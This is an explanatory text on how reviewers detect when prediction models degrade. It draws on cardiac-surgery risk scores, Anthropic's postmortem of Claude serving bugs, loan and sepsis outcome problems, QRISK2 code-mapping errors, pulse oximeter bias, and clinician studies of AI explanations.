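The EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, is a real example of a base rate that changed over many years. *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models* reports that the model is based on data from 13,302 patients, which researchers in eight European countries collected between September and December 1995. As the first section described, an analysis of operations in Great Britain and Ireland found that the model's predicted risk of death rose between 2001 and 2011 while the actual death rate fell.

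*Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) reports that analysis and examines the reasons. The average age of patients rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years. The share of operations that were only a coronary bypass, which carries a comparatively low risk, fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. The model rates older patients and more complex operations as riskier, so its average prediction rose. Meanwhile the underlying risk fell, and the model did not adequately adjust for that. In the terms of the first section, this was both covariate shift and concept drift.

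The gap also appears within a single age group. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a national series of operations from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 70 to 79, average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while the share who died in hospital fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

A surgeon with 150 patients a year could easily have missed the decline in deaths. At the average death rates of 4.1% and 2.8%, she would have expected about six deaths in 2001 and about four in 2011, and a yearly count of six varies by two or three in either direction by chance. The individual scores would also have looked reasonable, because an older patient who needs a complex operation does face a higher risk than a younger one with a simple bypass. But if she had added up all her patients' scores in 2011, when the average score was 7.6%, she would have found that the model predicted about 11 deaths, nearly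 three times as many as she should have expected.

The urn experiments are an imperfect model of this case because the death rate fell gradually over ten years, whereas the computer switched urns in a single step. Someone who watches a slow change also has no clear "before" to compare with the present.

Surgeons received a revised model, EuroSCORE II, in 2012. Van Dijk and colleagues examined its predictions for 103,404 operations in the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019. It overestimated deaths throughout, but its performance did not deteriorate. Even so, the quarterly ratio of actual to predicted deaths varied between 0.50 and 0.95. Each quarter averaged about 3,700 patients, of whom about 100 died. Anyone who compared only the highest quarter with the lowest would have thought the model had suddenly become much worse.

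A single hospital's figures vary far more. The Netherlands has 16 heart surgery centers, so an average one has about six deaths in three months, and chance alone would typically move its ratio by around 40% in either direction. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to tell when a model needs an update, even with a national registry. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, researchers recently developed a third version, EuroSCORE 3.

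### User reports about Claude

Users of a chatbot also judge one answer at a time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the AI company took weeks to discover that its model, Claude, was giving worse answers. Three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure had degraded some of the answers, so the cause was not a shift in inputs, and users were asking the same kinds of questions as before. The company still had to work out from scattered individual impressions whether the error rate had risen.

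The first bug appeared on August 5, 2025, and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Some users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found these reports difficult to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. If users normally disliked 5% of answers and disliked half of the misrouted ones, for example, the bug would have raised the overall share of disliked answers from 5% to only about 5.4%.

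On August 29, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers made the problem much larger. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Under the same assumptions, users would have disliked about 12% of answers. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the traffic change, which seemed routine. It had opened an investigation by then or soon after, because reports had become more frequent and persistent.

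The errors affected some users more than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their next messages were then likely to go there too. Some people therefore met the problem repeatedly while others saw normal answers, and their reports contradicted each other. Software changes on August 25 and 26 introduced two more bugs with different symptoms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which a user could recognize as a fault from a single answer. A misrouted request, by contrast, could simply produce a poorer answer than usual.

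Anthropic's own tests missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. This is Anthropic's own account, but in it the company criticizes its methods and admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Anthropic said it had since developed more sensitive tests and would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, since reports of specific changes and patterns had helped it isolate the bugs.

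## Outcomes that arrive late, in part or never

Claude's users could judge an answer as soon as they had read it, but a loan officer has to wait to see whether his borrowers repay, and sometimes he never learns whether a decision was right. His feedback can fail through delay, when outcomes come too late to be useful; through selection, when they come for only some cases; or through interference, when acting on a prediction changes the outcome that would have tested it.

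### Delay

Suppose that a loan runs for two years and that on January 1 the true default risk of loans scored at 3% rises to 4.5%. A default may come early, but a repayment, the usual outcome, takes the full two years. By the earlier estimate, ten officers who pool their records need about 11 months' worth of completed loans to detect this change, so with the two-year delay they detect it after about 35 months. In that time the bank approves about 2,900 loans using the outdated risk estimate, which lead to about 44 more defaults than it planned for.

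Counting defaults as they come in misleads the officers if the bank is growing. Say the bank has 1,000 completed loans, of which 45 defaulted, and 2,000 loans that are a few months old, of which ten have defaulted so far. The overall rate is 55 in 3,000, or 1.8%. That is below the stated 3%, although the true risk is 4.5%. A fair comparison needs loans of the same age, and a single officer may not have enough of them.

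Some medical predictions take much longer to test. When a doctor tells a 50-year-old that he has a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, she needs ten years to learn the full outcome, and by then the patient has often moved or changed doctors. A check in 2026 can use only predictions made by 2016, so it covers the patients, habits and drugs of that time.

One remedy is to track an earlier event that tends to go with the outcome. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, give the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival. A hospital can check how well the same model predicts five-day survival and treat a drop in performance as an early warning. Researchers who use such a *surrogate outcome* to test a drug must meet strict formal conditions. Feng and colleagues think monitoring can be less strict, because a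 false alarm about a model is much less serious than a wrong conclusion about a drug.

A bank could use missed payments in the first six months as a surrogate for default. But the link between the surrogate and the outcome can also shift. If the bank starts to let struggling borrowers postpone their first payments, early missed payments will fall even if just as many of these borrowers eventually default.

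### Selection

Courts lack outcomes for some bail cases, just as the loan officer lacks them for the applicants he refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. The next table shows what our two reviewers learn.

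| Case | If there is no default or sepsis | If there is |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant | Repayment, at the end of the loan | Default, after months or years |
| Refused applicant | Nothing | Nothing |
| Patient with an alert | A false alert, if the doctor examines the patient | A right alert, unless treatment prevents the illness |
| Patient without an alert | Seldom anything | Sepsis, if someone diagnoses it and notices that no alert came |

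The doctor can estimate the positive predictive value from the alerts alone, but to estimate sensitivity she would also need the outcomes of patients without alerts. At the Boston figures, about 860 of every 1,000 hospitalizations produce no alert, and about 13 of those patients develop sepsis. If sensitivity fell from 62% to 50%, that number would rise to about 17. Patients with sepsis usually get sicker, so someone will probably diagnose most of them eventually. But this often happens on another ward, where nobody has a reason to ask whether the model should have flagged them earlier.

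Selection hides overestimates of risk from the officer much better than underestimates. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a stated risk above 5%. If the true risk of self-employed applicants rises from 3% to 8% while the model still gives them 3%, the bank lends to them and the defaults eventually reveal the error. If their true risk falls from 8% to 3% while the model still gives them 8%, the bank turns them all away. None of them gets the chance to repay, so the bank's own records will never show that the model now overestimates their risk.

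The bank's records can also be misleading when the officer approves some of the applicants at a given score and refuses others. Suppose 200 applicants have a stated risk of 6%, and the officer talks to them all and approves the 100 who reassure him. Three of those 100 default, and nine of the other 100 would have defaulted if approved. The model is calibrated, since 12 in 200 is 6%, but the bank sees a default rate of 3% and may conclude that the model is too cautious.

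Now suppose the economy worsens, so that five of the approved 100 default and 15 of the refused 100 would have. The true risk across all 200 is 10%, but the bank sees only the 5% default rate among the approved. That is still below the stated 6%, so the model looks slightly cautious even though it understates the risk by four percentage points. The officer's judgment made the approved loans safer but also hid the shift.

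Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm with judges, who make millions of jail-or-release decisions each year. Judges may also respond to things that aren't in any record, as the officer did when he talked to his applicants.

*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial solution called *contraction*, which relies on some decision makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to officers at random, and one officer approves 90 of every 100 while a stricter colleague approves 70. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, removes the 20 that the model rates as riskiest, and compares defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the strict officer's 70. All these outcomes are on record, so she doesn't have to guess whether refused applicants would have defaulted.

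Contraction compares a model's ranking with human judgment, so the bank could not use it to check whether a 6% score still means 6%. It also provides no information about the ten applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. And it requires the records of several officers, so an officer could not use it while reviewing a single file.

Researchers are still working on this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, comments on new statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for it and demonstrated in criminal justice. He says the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

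A bank could get the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it refused 300 applicants a year and expected 12% of them to default, a sample of 30 loans would produce three or four defaults. The sample would cost the bank money and still be too small to detect anything but a very large shift in a single year.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

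Even if the doctor learns the outcome of every alert, she may not be able to tell which alerts were right. Feng and colleagues describe a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next 30 minutes. The staff give fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure, and half an hour later the patient is fine. Either the warning was wrong or the treatment worked, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

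Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more a model and the treatments that follow it improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues illustrate this in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) with a model that warns of septic shock, the stage of sepsis at which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors who give fluids and hydrocortisone at once may prevent the shock, and the model will then seem to have overestimated the risk.

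To see how large the effect can be, suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and 100 of them would go into shock under ordinary care. A model flags 150 patients, including 75 of those 100. The hospital first runs the model without showing the alerts to doctors, then lets doctors treat every flagged patient early, which prevents shock in two thirds of the 75. The last column of the table describes a different hospital, where shock has become half as common, the model has become worse at finding it, and early treatment does nothing.

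| Per 1,000 patients with sepsis | Alerts hidden | Sound model, treatment works | Worse model, treatment useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Alerts followed by shock | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Shocks without an alert | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Shocks if nobody acted on alerts | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The second and third hospitals differ only in the last row, which neither can observe. In the second, the model has prevented 50 cases of shock, while in the third it has wasted 150 treatments. A doctor who treats a flagged patient and sees no shock learns nothing about which of the two hospitals she works in, because that outcome has an 83% chance in both, giving a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The ratio is also 1 for every other combination of alert and outcome, so nobody can tell the hospitals apart from a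 tally of alerts and shocks, however many patients it covers. Waiting longer helps when outcomes are delayed, and collecting more cases helps when a shift is small, but neither helps here.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, treats this as a distribution shift caused by the model's own deployment. In its notation, 𝒟(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. For the ward this is a form of concept drift. The same heart rate and blood pressure now carry a lower risk of shock, because an alert and a treatment follow them. In the survey's lending example, customers change their finances to get a better score until the score no longer works. An applicant might move a debt into a relative's name before applying, and the officer would see a file that looks safe.

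Retraining the model on the new data can make things worse. In the second hospital, only 17% of flagged patients went into shock. A model retrained on those records, without information about the treatment, would give similar patients a risk of 17%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts or get early treatment, and the 50 shocks that treatment had prevented would occur. Van Calster and colleagues note that the original predictions came from data in which no model had prompted any treatment. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting a model may not always be the most effective response.

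Interference can also make a bad prediction look good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, mentions that a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can itself cause the death. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital excludes anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so he doesn't get ECMO, and he dies. When developers retrain the model on several years of such cases, it predicts 0%. A doctor who reviewed these deaths one at a time would find each prediction correct.

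van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen even in a very simple setting. They imagine a cancer center that gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

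The *AUC* measures accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. Suppose that equal numbers of patients have slow and fast tumors, and that with radiotherapy 60% of those with slow tumors and 40% of those with fast ones survive six months. If a new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumors and their survival drops to 25%, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the policy has harmed some of them.

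A falling AUC can likewise accompany a policy that helps patients. Interpreting the change requires knowing whether the outcome is desirable and whether doctors previously treated everybody or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, because doctors either treat each group as they did before or have changed a treatment that has no effect on that group. In the example of the two hospitals, the hospital could have kept its 50% positive predictive value only if the early treatment had failed.

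The paper's proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the results show what can happen, not how often it does. Still, they suggest that some disappointing published results may deserve a second look. The paper mentions a 2021 validation of the earlier version of the Epic sepsis model, where low accuracy might partly reflect useful alerts, though it does not show that this was the case.

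Hospitals can separate the two explanations by withholding some predictions at random. Suppose our hospital hides the scores of 100 of its 1,000 patients, about 15 of whom would have had an alert. If the model is sound, seven or eight of the 15 will go into shock, compared with two or three if it has degraded. But if the model is sound and treatment works, hiding the scores will also cause about five preventable shocks. Feng and colleagues consider random withholding the best approach statistically, but they say that its ethics need examination. The alternative is to adjust for treatment with statistical methods that depend on strong assumptions, which must hold at every point in time if data keep arriving. Feng and colleagues conclude that there is no definitive solution yet.

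Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or groups of caregivers to work with or without the model, then compare patients' outcomes rather than the model's accuracy. These trials can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that patients and practice may shift in the meantime. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a smaller test that intervenes on a fixed number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. That answer can change, so monitoring requires repeating the test.

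An easier check is to record how often doctors act on the alerts, which Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest. If doctors treated only 30 of the 150 flagged patients, early treatment could have prevented at most 30 shocks, which would not fully explain the fall from 75 to 25. If they treated all 150, early treatment might explain the whole fall. But many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for even routine monitoring, according to Okunola's review of clinical deployments, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

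### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

A reviewer who doesn't know the outcomes still has to decide how far to trust the model. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure.

In the experiment, 301 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, predicted the results of real speed dates. Each task showed 22 facts about a participant and his or her date, such as their ages and how attractive the participant found the date. The subject predicted whether the participant wanted to meet again, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. No subject learned which answers were right.

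The first 20 tasks were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed. Lu and Yin divided the subjects into three groups, for which the model matched the pilot majority's answer on 40%, 70% and 100% of these tasks. It was correct on 14 of the 20 in every group. The last ten tasks were ones on which people felt unsure, and all three groups saw the same model predictions on them. Any difference between the groups in how much subjects followed the model on these ten tasks therefore had to come from the first 20.

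Subjects who had seen more agreement followed the model more often, whether its predictions were right or wrong. The difference was clearest between the 40% and 100% groups. It was about a third of a standard deviation in how often subjects' final answers matched the model's, and about half a standard deviation in how often they switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing. Subjects who had seen more agreement also rated the model as more accurate, competent and trustworthy.

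Agreement was a poor guide in this experiment. The pilot majority was confidently wrong on six of the first 20 tasks, and the model with 100% agreement made the same six mistakes. The model with 40% agreement got those six tasks right and made its mistakes on other tasks. Subjects relied on it least, although it could have corrected the errors that people were least likely to notice in themselves.

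In the second experiment, 466 new subjects did the same tasks with a model that agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 tasks and was correct on either 50% or 80% of them. After those 20 tasks, Lu and Yin told each subject the model's overall accuracy. Subjects then relied more on the model if it was more accurate, and the level of agreement had no significant overall effect. A single accuracy figure covering many cases was enough to outweigh the impression that subjects had formed from individual cases. But Lu and Yin warn that accuracy on a small set of tasks may not match accuracy in general. Likewise, accuracy measured before a distribution shift may not match accuracy after it.

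The third experiment had 402 subjects, with 12 tasks in the first part and ten in the second, again without feedback. The model always agreed with the majority on eight of the 12, but Lu and Yin varied how confident people would be on the tasks where they agreed or disagreed with it. Because actual agreement still differed between the groups, they analyzed the 308 subjects whose agreement was similar. Disagreeing with the model on tasks they felt confident about reduced people's reliance on it if they had also felt confident when they agreed, but made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed while unsure. Lu and Yin see a risk that people who feel they lack expertise will not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

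Agreement can be informative if the reviewer and the model make their mistakes independently. If the reviewer is right on 90% of the cases she is confident about and the model is right on 80% of them, the two will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of those cases. If the model's accuracy falls to 60%, agreement falls to 58%. The reviewer could notice this drop by keeping a tally, but that would again mean pooling many cases.

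If the loan officer and the model make the same mistakes, they may agree as often after the shift as before it. Suppose the officer learned his job in the same years of low interest rates that produced the bank's training data. After rates rise, he and the model both underestimate the risk of applicants with variable-rate mortgages, and their continued agreement reassures him. If the bank then installs a model trained on data from the new conditions, its predictions will differ from his on exactly these applicants, and he may trust it less than the old one.

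Lu and Yin studied laypeople predicting the results of dates, and they caution against assuming that experts would behave the same way in high-stakes decisions such as medical ones. A doctor has better grounds for her confidence than someone guessing about strangers. But every subject had to make a prediction before seeing the model's, whereas a ward doctor often sees the model's alert first, so her own judgment of the patient may already depend on the model.

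## Inputs the reviewer does not see or cannot check

Even a doctor who judges the patient before looking at the alert is comparing her judgment with an answer computed from stored values. Those values pass through several steps between the bedside and the screen, and she can check few of those steps.

### From the record to the screen

Suppose a patient on the ward has a blood lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, high enough to make a doctor consider sepsis. The hospital has just bought a new analyzer, and the laboratory files its results under a new code. The next table shows what happens to the result on its way to a sepsis model that uses lactate.

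| Step | What happens to the lactate result | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The analyzer measures 4.1 | The number in the chart |
| Coding | The laboratory's software files it under the new code | The word "lactate", but not the code |
| Mapping | Other software looks under the old code for a value to pass to the model, and finds none | Nothing |
| Missing-value rule | The software fills the gap with a normal value, 1.2 | Nothing |
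| Model | The model calculates a score from 1.2 and its other inputs | Nothing |
| Display | The score is 17, below the alert threshold of 25 | The score, if she looks it up |

The doctor may well treat the patient anyway, because she has read 4.1 in the chart. She would conclude that the model missed a case. But the model misses many sepsis patients even when everything works, so she would have no particular reason to suspect the software.

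When hospitals moved from one international list of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, although patients were no sicker or healthier than before. Finlayson and colleagues cite this finding in the supplement to their letter, from an analysis of insurance claims for more than 18 million American adults.

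A model may also depend on something in the record that a doctor would not think to read. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the time a test was ordered mattered more to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests from the morning to the night, the model's predictions could change even if every result stayed the same.

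Rules for filling in missing values can produce a plausible prediction from no patient data. Thomas and Thimbleby (2018), in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, tried the web version of QRISK, a British calculator that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. When they pressed the reset button, it reported a risk of 12.3%, because the cleared form contained the values of a 64-year-old white non-smoker without diabetes. The calculator had no way to distinguish these defaults from a real patient's data. The result exceeded 10%, the risk above which English guidelines recommend offering cholesterol-lowering statins if lifestyle changes don't work or aren't appropriate.

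### Hidden inputs and shared inputs

Let *t* be the patient's true condition, *r* what the reviewer reads in the record, and *m* what the model receives. In a *hidden input*, *m* differs from *r*, as with the lactate. In a *shared input*, *m* and *r* are the same distorted measurement, which differs from *t*.

The reviewer already has the information that would expose a fault in a hidden input, but she doesn't see it next to the value the model received. Comparing values wouldn't expose a fault in a shared input, because she and the model have the same value, so she would need another measurement of the patient.

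### QRISK2 in the SystmOne software

English general practitioners (GPs) used QRISK2, a version of a heart-risk calculator, to help decide who should get statins. It used 15 values, including age, blood pressure, smoking, and yes-or-no entries for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis. ClinRisk developed it, and the software supplier TPP built it into SystmOne, the record system in about a third of English practices. A GP could open the calculator and find the form already filled in from the patient's record.

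The software stores each diagnosis as a code. QRISK2 used Read 2 codes and SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so TPP had to translate between them. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that QRISK2 already lacked some clinical codes before TPP integrated it, and that translation errors made the problem worse.

Suppose a patient's rheumatoid arthritis raises her ten-year risk from 9.3% to 13%. If the translation loses the code for arthritis, the calculator gives 9.3%. Her GP knows about the arthritis, but 9.3% doesn't look wrong to him, because he relies on the calculator to work out how much arthritis adds. The error moves her from above the 10% threshold to below it, and it would take ten years to learn her full outcome.

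*QRISK2 review process* (Geddes, 2016), a letter from NHS England to practices, describes which scores were at risk. Scores since 2009 might be wrong if SystmOne had filled in the form from the record, or if a practice had used QRISK2 to search its records for high-risk patients. The mapping errors did not affect scores from the web version, or scores for which a GP had cleared the form and typed in the patient's data and medical history. Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) quotes the regulator as saying that the problem lay in "the interaction between QRisk2 and TPP". Thomas and Thimbleby point out that the peer-reviewed validation of QRISK was purely numerical and assumed correct data. It could not have revealed a mistake in a supplier's translation table.

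TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Spread evenly over the seven years since 2009, that is just over one patient a month in a practice that may have several doctors. The total is a rough estimate and may leave out people whose scores changed too little to matter, because NHS England described the 100 per practice as an upper figure for patients whose records might need a review.

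#### How the fault came to light

According to Geddes, TPP identified the mapping errors in April 2016. How TPP found them is not public. NHS England's minutes of a private board meeting in July 2016, *Board Meeting Held in Private* (2019), record that TPP "had recently discovered an error", but NHS England blacked out the surrounding details before publishing the minutes.

The date is also uncertain. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, broke the story in May 2016, and its second report raised doubts about the official account. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the calculator. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had ordered TPP to disable it, planned to investigate whether it should have stayed active for so long after the first signs of trouble. Digital Health's *TPP contracts under review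 while QRisk2 issue is resolved* (2016) reports TPP's statement that it responded as soon as it identified the issues. The first lists of patients that practices received went back only to October 2015, so TPP may at first have known of a more recent fault and found the older ones later.

No doctor notices a wrong score in any of these accounts. A doctor may have noticed one without anyone recording it, but the errors had been there for up to seven years by the time the supplier announced them. GPs who started using the built-in calculator after 2009 also had no earlier, correct period to compare it with.

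Yet a GP could have found this fault with a single patient by noting the score from the pre-filled form, clearing the form and typing in the same patient's data. She would have seen two different scores for one person, without needing a base rate or an outcome. If, say, one in 20 pre-filled scores was wrong, checking ten patients this way would have given her a 40% chance of finding at least one discrepancy, and checking 45 a 90% chance. But pre-filled forms are meant to save doctors typing, so few would have had a reason to do this. NHS England did not explain whether the wrong entries were visible on the form. If they were, a GP could have caught some of them by comparing each field with the record, which takes about as long as typing.

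She would also have needed someone to tell. Finlayson and colleagues want front-line clinicians to report mapping errors after a software update. But HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, found that staff had few ways to raise concerns about electronic record systems and that reports often led to little action.

#### How much harm it did

The regulator thought the overall risk was low. Its statement on the finished investigation (MHRA, 2016) confirmed that some scores had been too high and others too low, and that TPP had fixed the problem, but gave no figures for the risk. Geddes wrote that in tests the average gap between old and new scores was relatively small, and that the main danger was to patients whose score had crossed a treatment threshold.

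That is a reasonable argument about the whole group, but it is less reassuring for a person who went without a statin because his score was 9.3% when it should have been 13%. Grant Ingrams, a GP who helped lead the profession's committee on software, told Pulse that errors in either direction could have caused harm. A patient whose risk was underestimated might already have had a stroke, and one whose risk was overestimated might have had side effects from a drug he didn't need.

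Correcting the software did not show which past scores had been wrong. TPP recalculated each patient's risk from current data, so a score could have changed because the mapping error had been fixed, or because the patient was older or had started treatment. If a man had scored 12%, taken statins for three years and now scored 9%, the first score might have been too high, or the statins might have lowered his cholesterol. NHS England's clinical directors advised GPs to tell such patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be. The patients could then choose whether to stay on the drug or try stopping it.

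The review took more than a year. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices could claim £6.50 for each affected patient and had until the end of October 2017 to start any necessary treatment. TPP provided the money, which would have come to about £1.7 million if practices had claimed for 260,000 patients.

#### Typing the data by hand

If doctors entered the data themselves, they would know what the calculator received, unlike in the QRISK2 case, but they would make other mistakes. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* reports that GP software had still not included QRISK2's successor, QRISK3, by September 2025, so a GP had to type 22 items into a website to use it. If one typed item in 200 were wrong, about one form in ten would contain an error. Doctors mostly avoided the typing by using the older QRISK2,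 which is less accurate, for 92% of risk scores in 2023/24, about 8 million times.

Ardens' *QRISK3 calculator*, a help page from a company that makes templates for GP software, cites the 2016 alert as one reason the company decided not to build a version that reads the record. It also warns GPs about errors when they type the values into the website. Unlike a typing mistake, which affects one patient and is visible on the screen to the GP who made it, a mapping error affects every patient with the same code in every practice that uses the software, and none of their GPs can see it in the record.

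### Pulse oximeters

Retyping the data would change nothing when the input is shared. The clearest example is the pulse oximeter, which uses no artificial intelligence. It is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates how much of the blood's hemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, which may make the reading too high.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared about 48,000 oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, which measure oxygen directly, taken at nearly the same time. They counted how often the blood test showed a dangerously low saturation, below 88%, when the oximeter had shown a reassuring 92% to 96%. At the University of Michigan this happened with 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from white patients, compared with 17.0% and 6.2% in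 a second set of patients from intensive care units at 178 hospitals. The hospital records gave each patient's race but not skin color, so the researchers used race as a rough substitute.

A doctor and a sepsis model that both rely on an oximeter reading of 94% have the same figure for the patient's oxygen, and it may be wrong. An arterial test can show that this patient's reading was wrong, but not that the device is biased, because such errors sometimes happen with white patients too. If a hospital knew that the normal rate of these errors was 3.6% and suspected 11.7% among its Black patients, it would need about 50 paired readings from them in the 92–96% range to detect the bias, using the method from the section on single outcomes. That is not a large number for a hospital, but the test requires a needle in an artery, and staff order it mainly when they are already worried about a patient,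 so a reassuring oximeter reading makes them less likely to order it.

A bias already present in a model's training data contributes to a distribution shift when the mix of patients changes, though the bias is not itself a shift. By the Michigan figures, if a tenth of a hospital's readings between 92% and 96% come from Black patients and the rest from white patients, about 4.4% of those readings come from patients whose true saturation is dangerously low. If half come from Black patients, the figure is about 7.7%. The same reading then carries a higher risk than before, and neither the doctor nor the model has any sign of it.

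The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in February 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of oximeters. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test a device on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 the FDA proposed tests on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Those tests would find the bias as Sjoding and colleagues did, by pairing many readings with blood tests.

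New laboratory tests can create shared inputs too. Finlayson and colleagues describe blood tests for troponin, a protein the heart releases when damaged. A positive result on the older tests almost always meant a heart attack, but the newer, more sensitive tests can be positive for many other reasons. A model built on the old tests will misread the new results, and doctors have had trouble adapting to them as well.

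### Whether explanations supply the missing view

Developers often suggest giving the reviewer an explanation of each prediction. For images, this is usually a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. For a sepsis score, it might be a list of the inputs that raised the score.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read online descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions, either from a reasonably accurate model or from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One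 biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see heat maps.

| | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good. Heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out a real benefit. Its margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and the larger gain would have undone more than half of the damage.

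Clinicians could have found a clue in the heat maps. For the model biased by age, the colored areas included bone, which tends to be less dense in old people, whereas a doctor looking for pneumonia would examine the lungs. Most clinicians apparently did not take this as a warning, and about two thirds did not know that a model could be biased in this way. Clinicians with more training might do better, though busy ones on a ward might do worse because, unlike the participants, they have other patients waiting.

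Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) later found a similar pattern in *Care to Explain?*. They asked 220 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw a comparison with typical images of the disease. When the advice was correct, accuracy was higher with the marked area (92.8%) than with the comparison (85.3%). When the advice was wrong, the marked area gave no protection, and accuracy was very low with either explanation (23.6% and 26.1%).

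These experiments tested a different failure from the one in SystmOne. The clinician had the same X-ray as the model but could not see the rule by which the model reached its answer. When an input is hidden, a heat map is less useful than a list of the values the model received. If the ward doctor had seen "lactate 1.2" next to the score, she could have compared it with the 4.1 in the chart. Similarly, Thomas and Thimbleby want the heart-risk form to distinguish values that someone entered from those that the software filled in.

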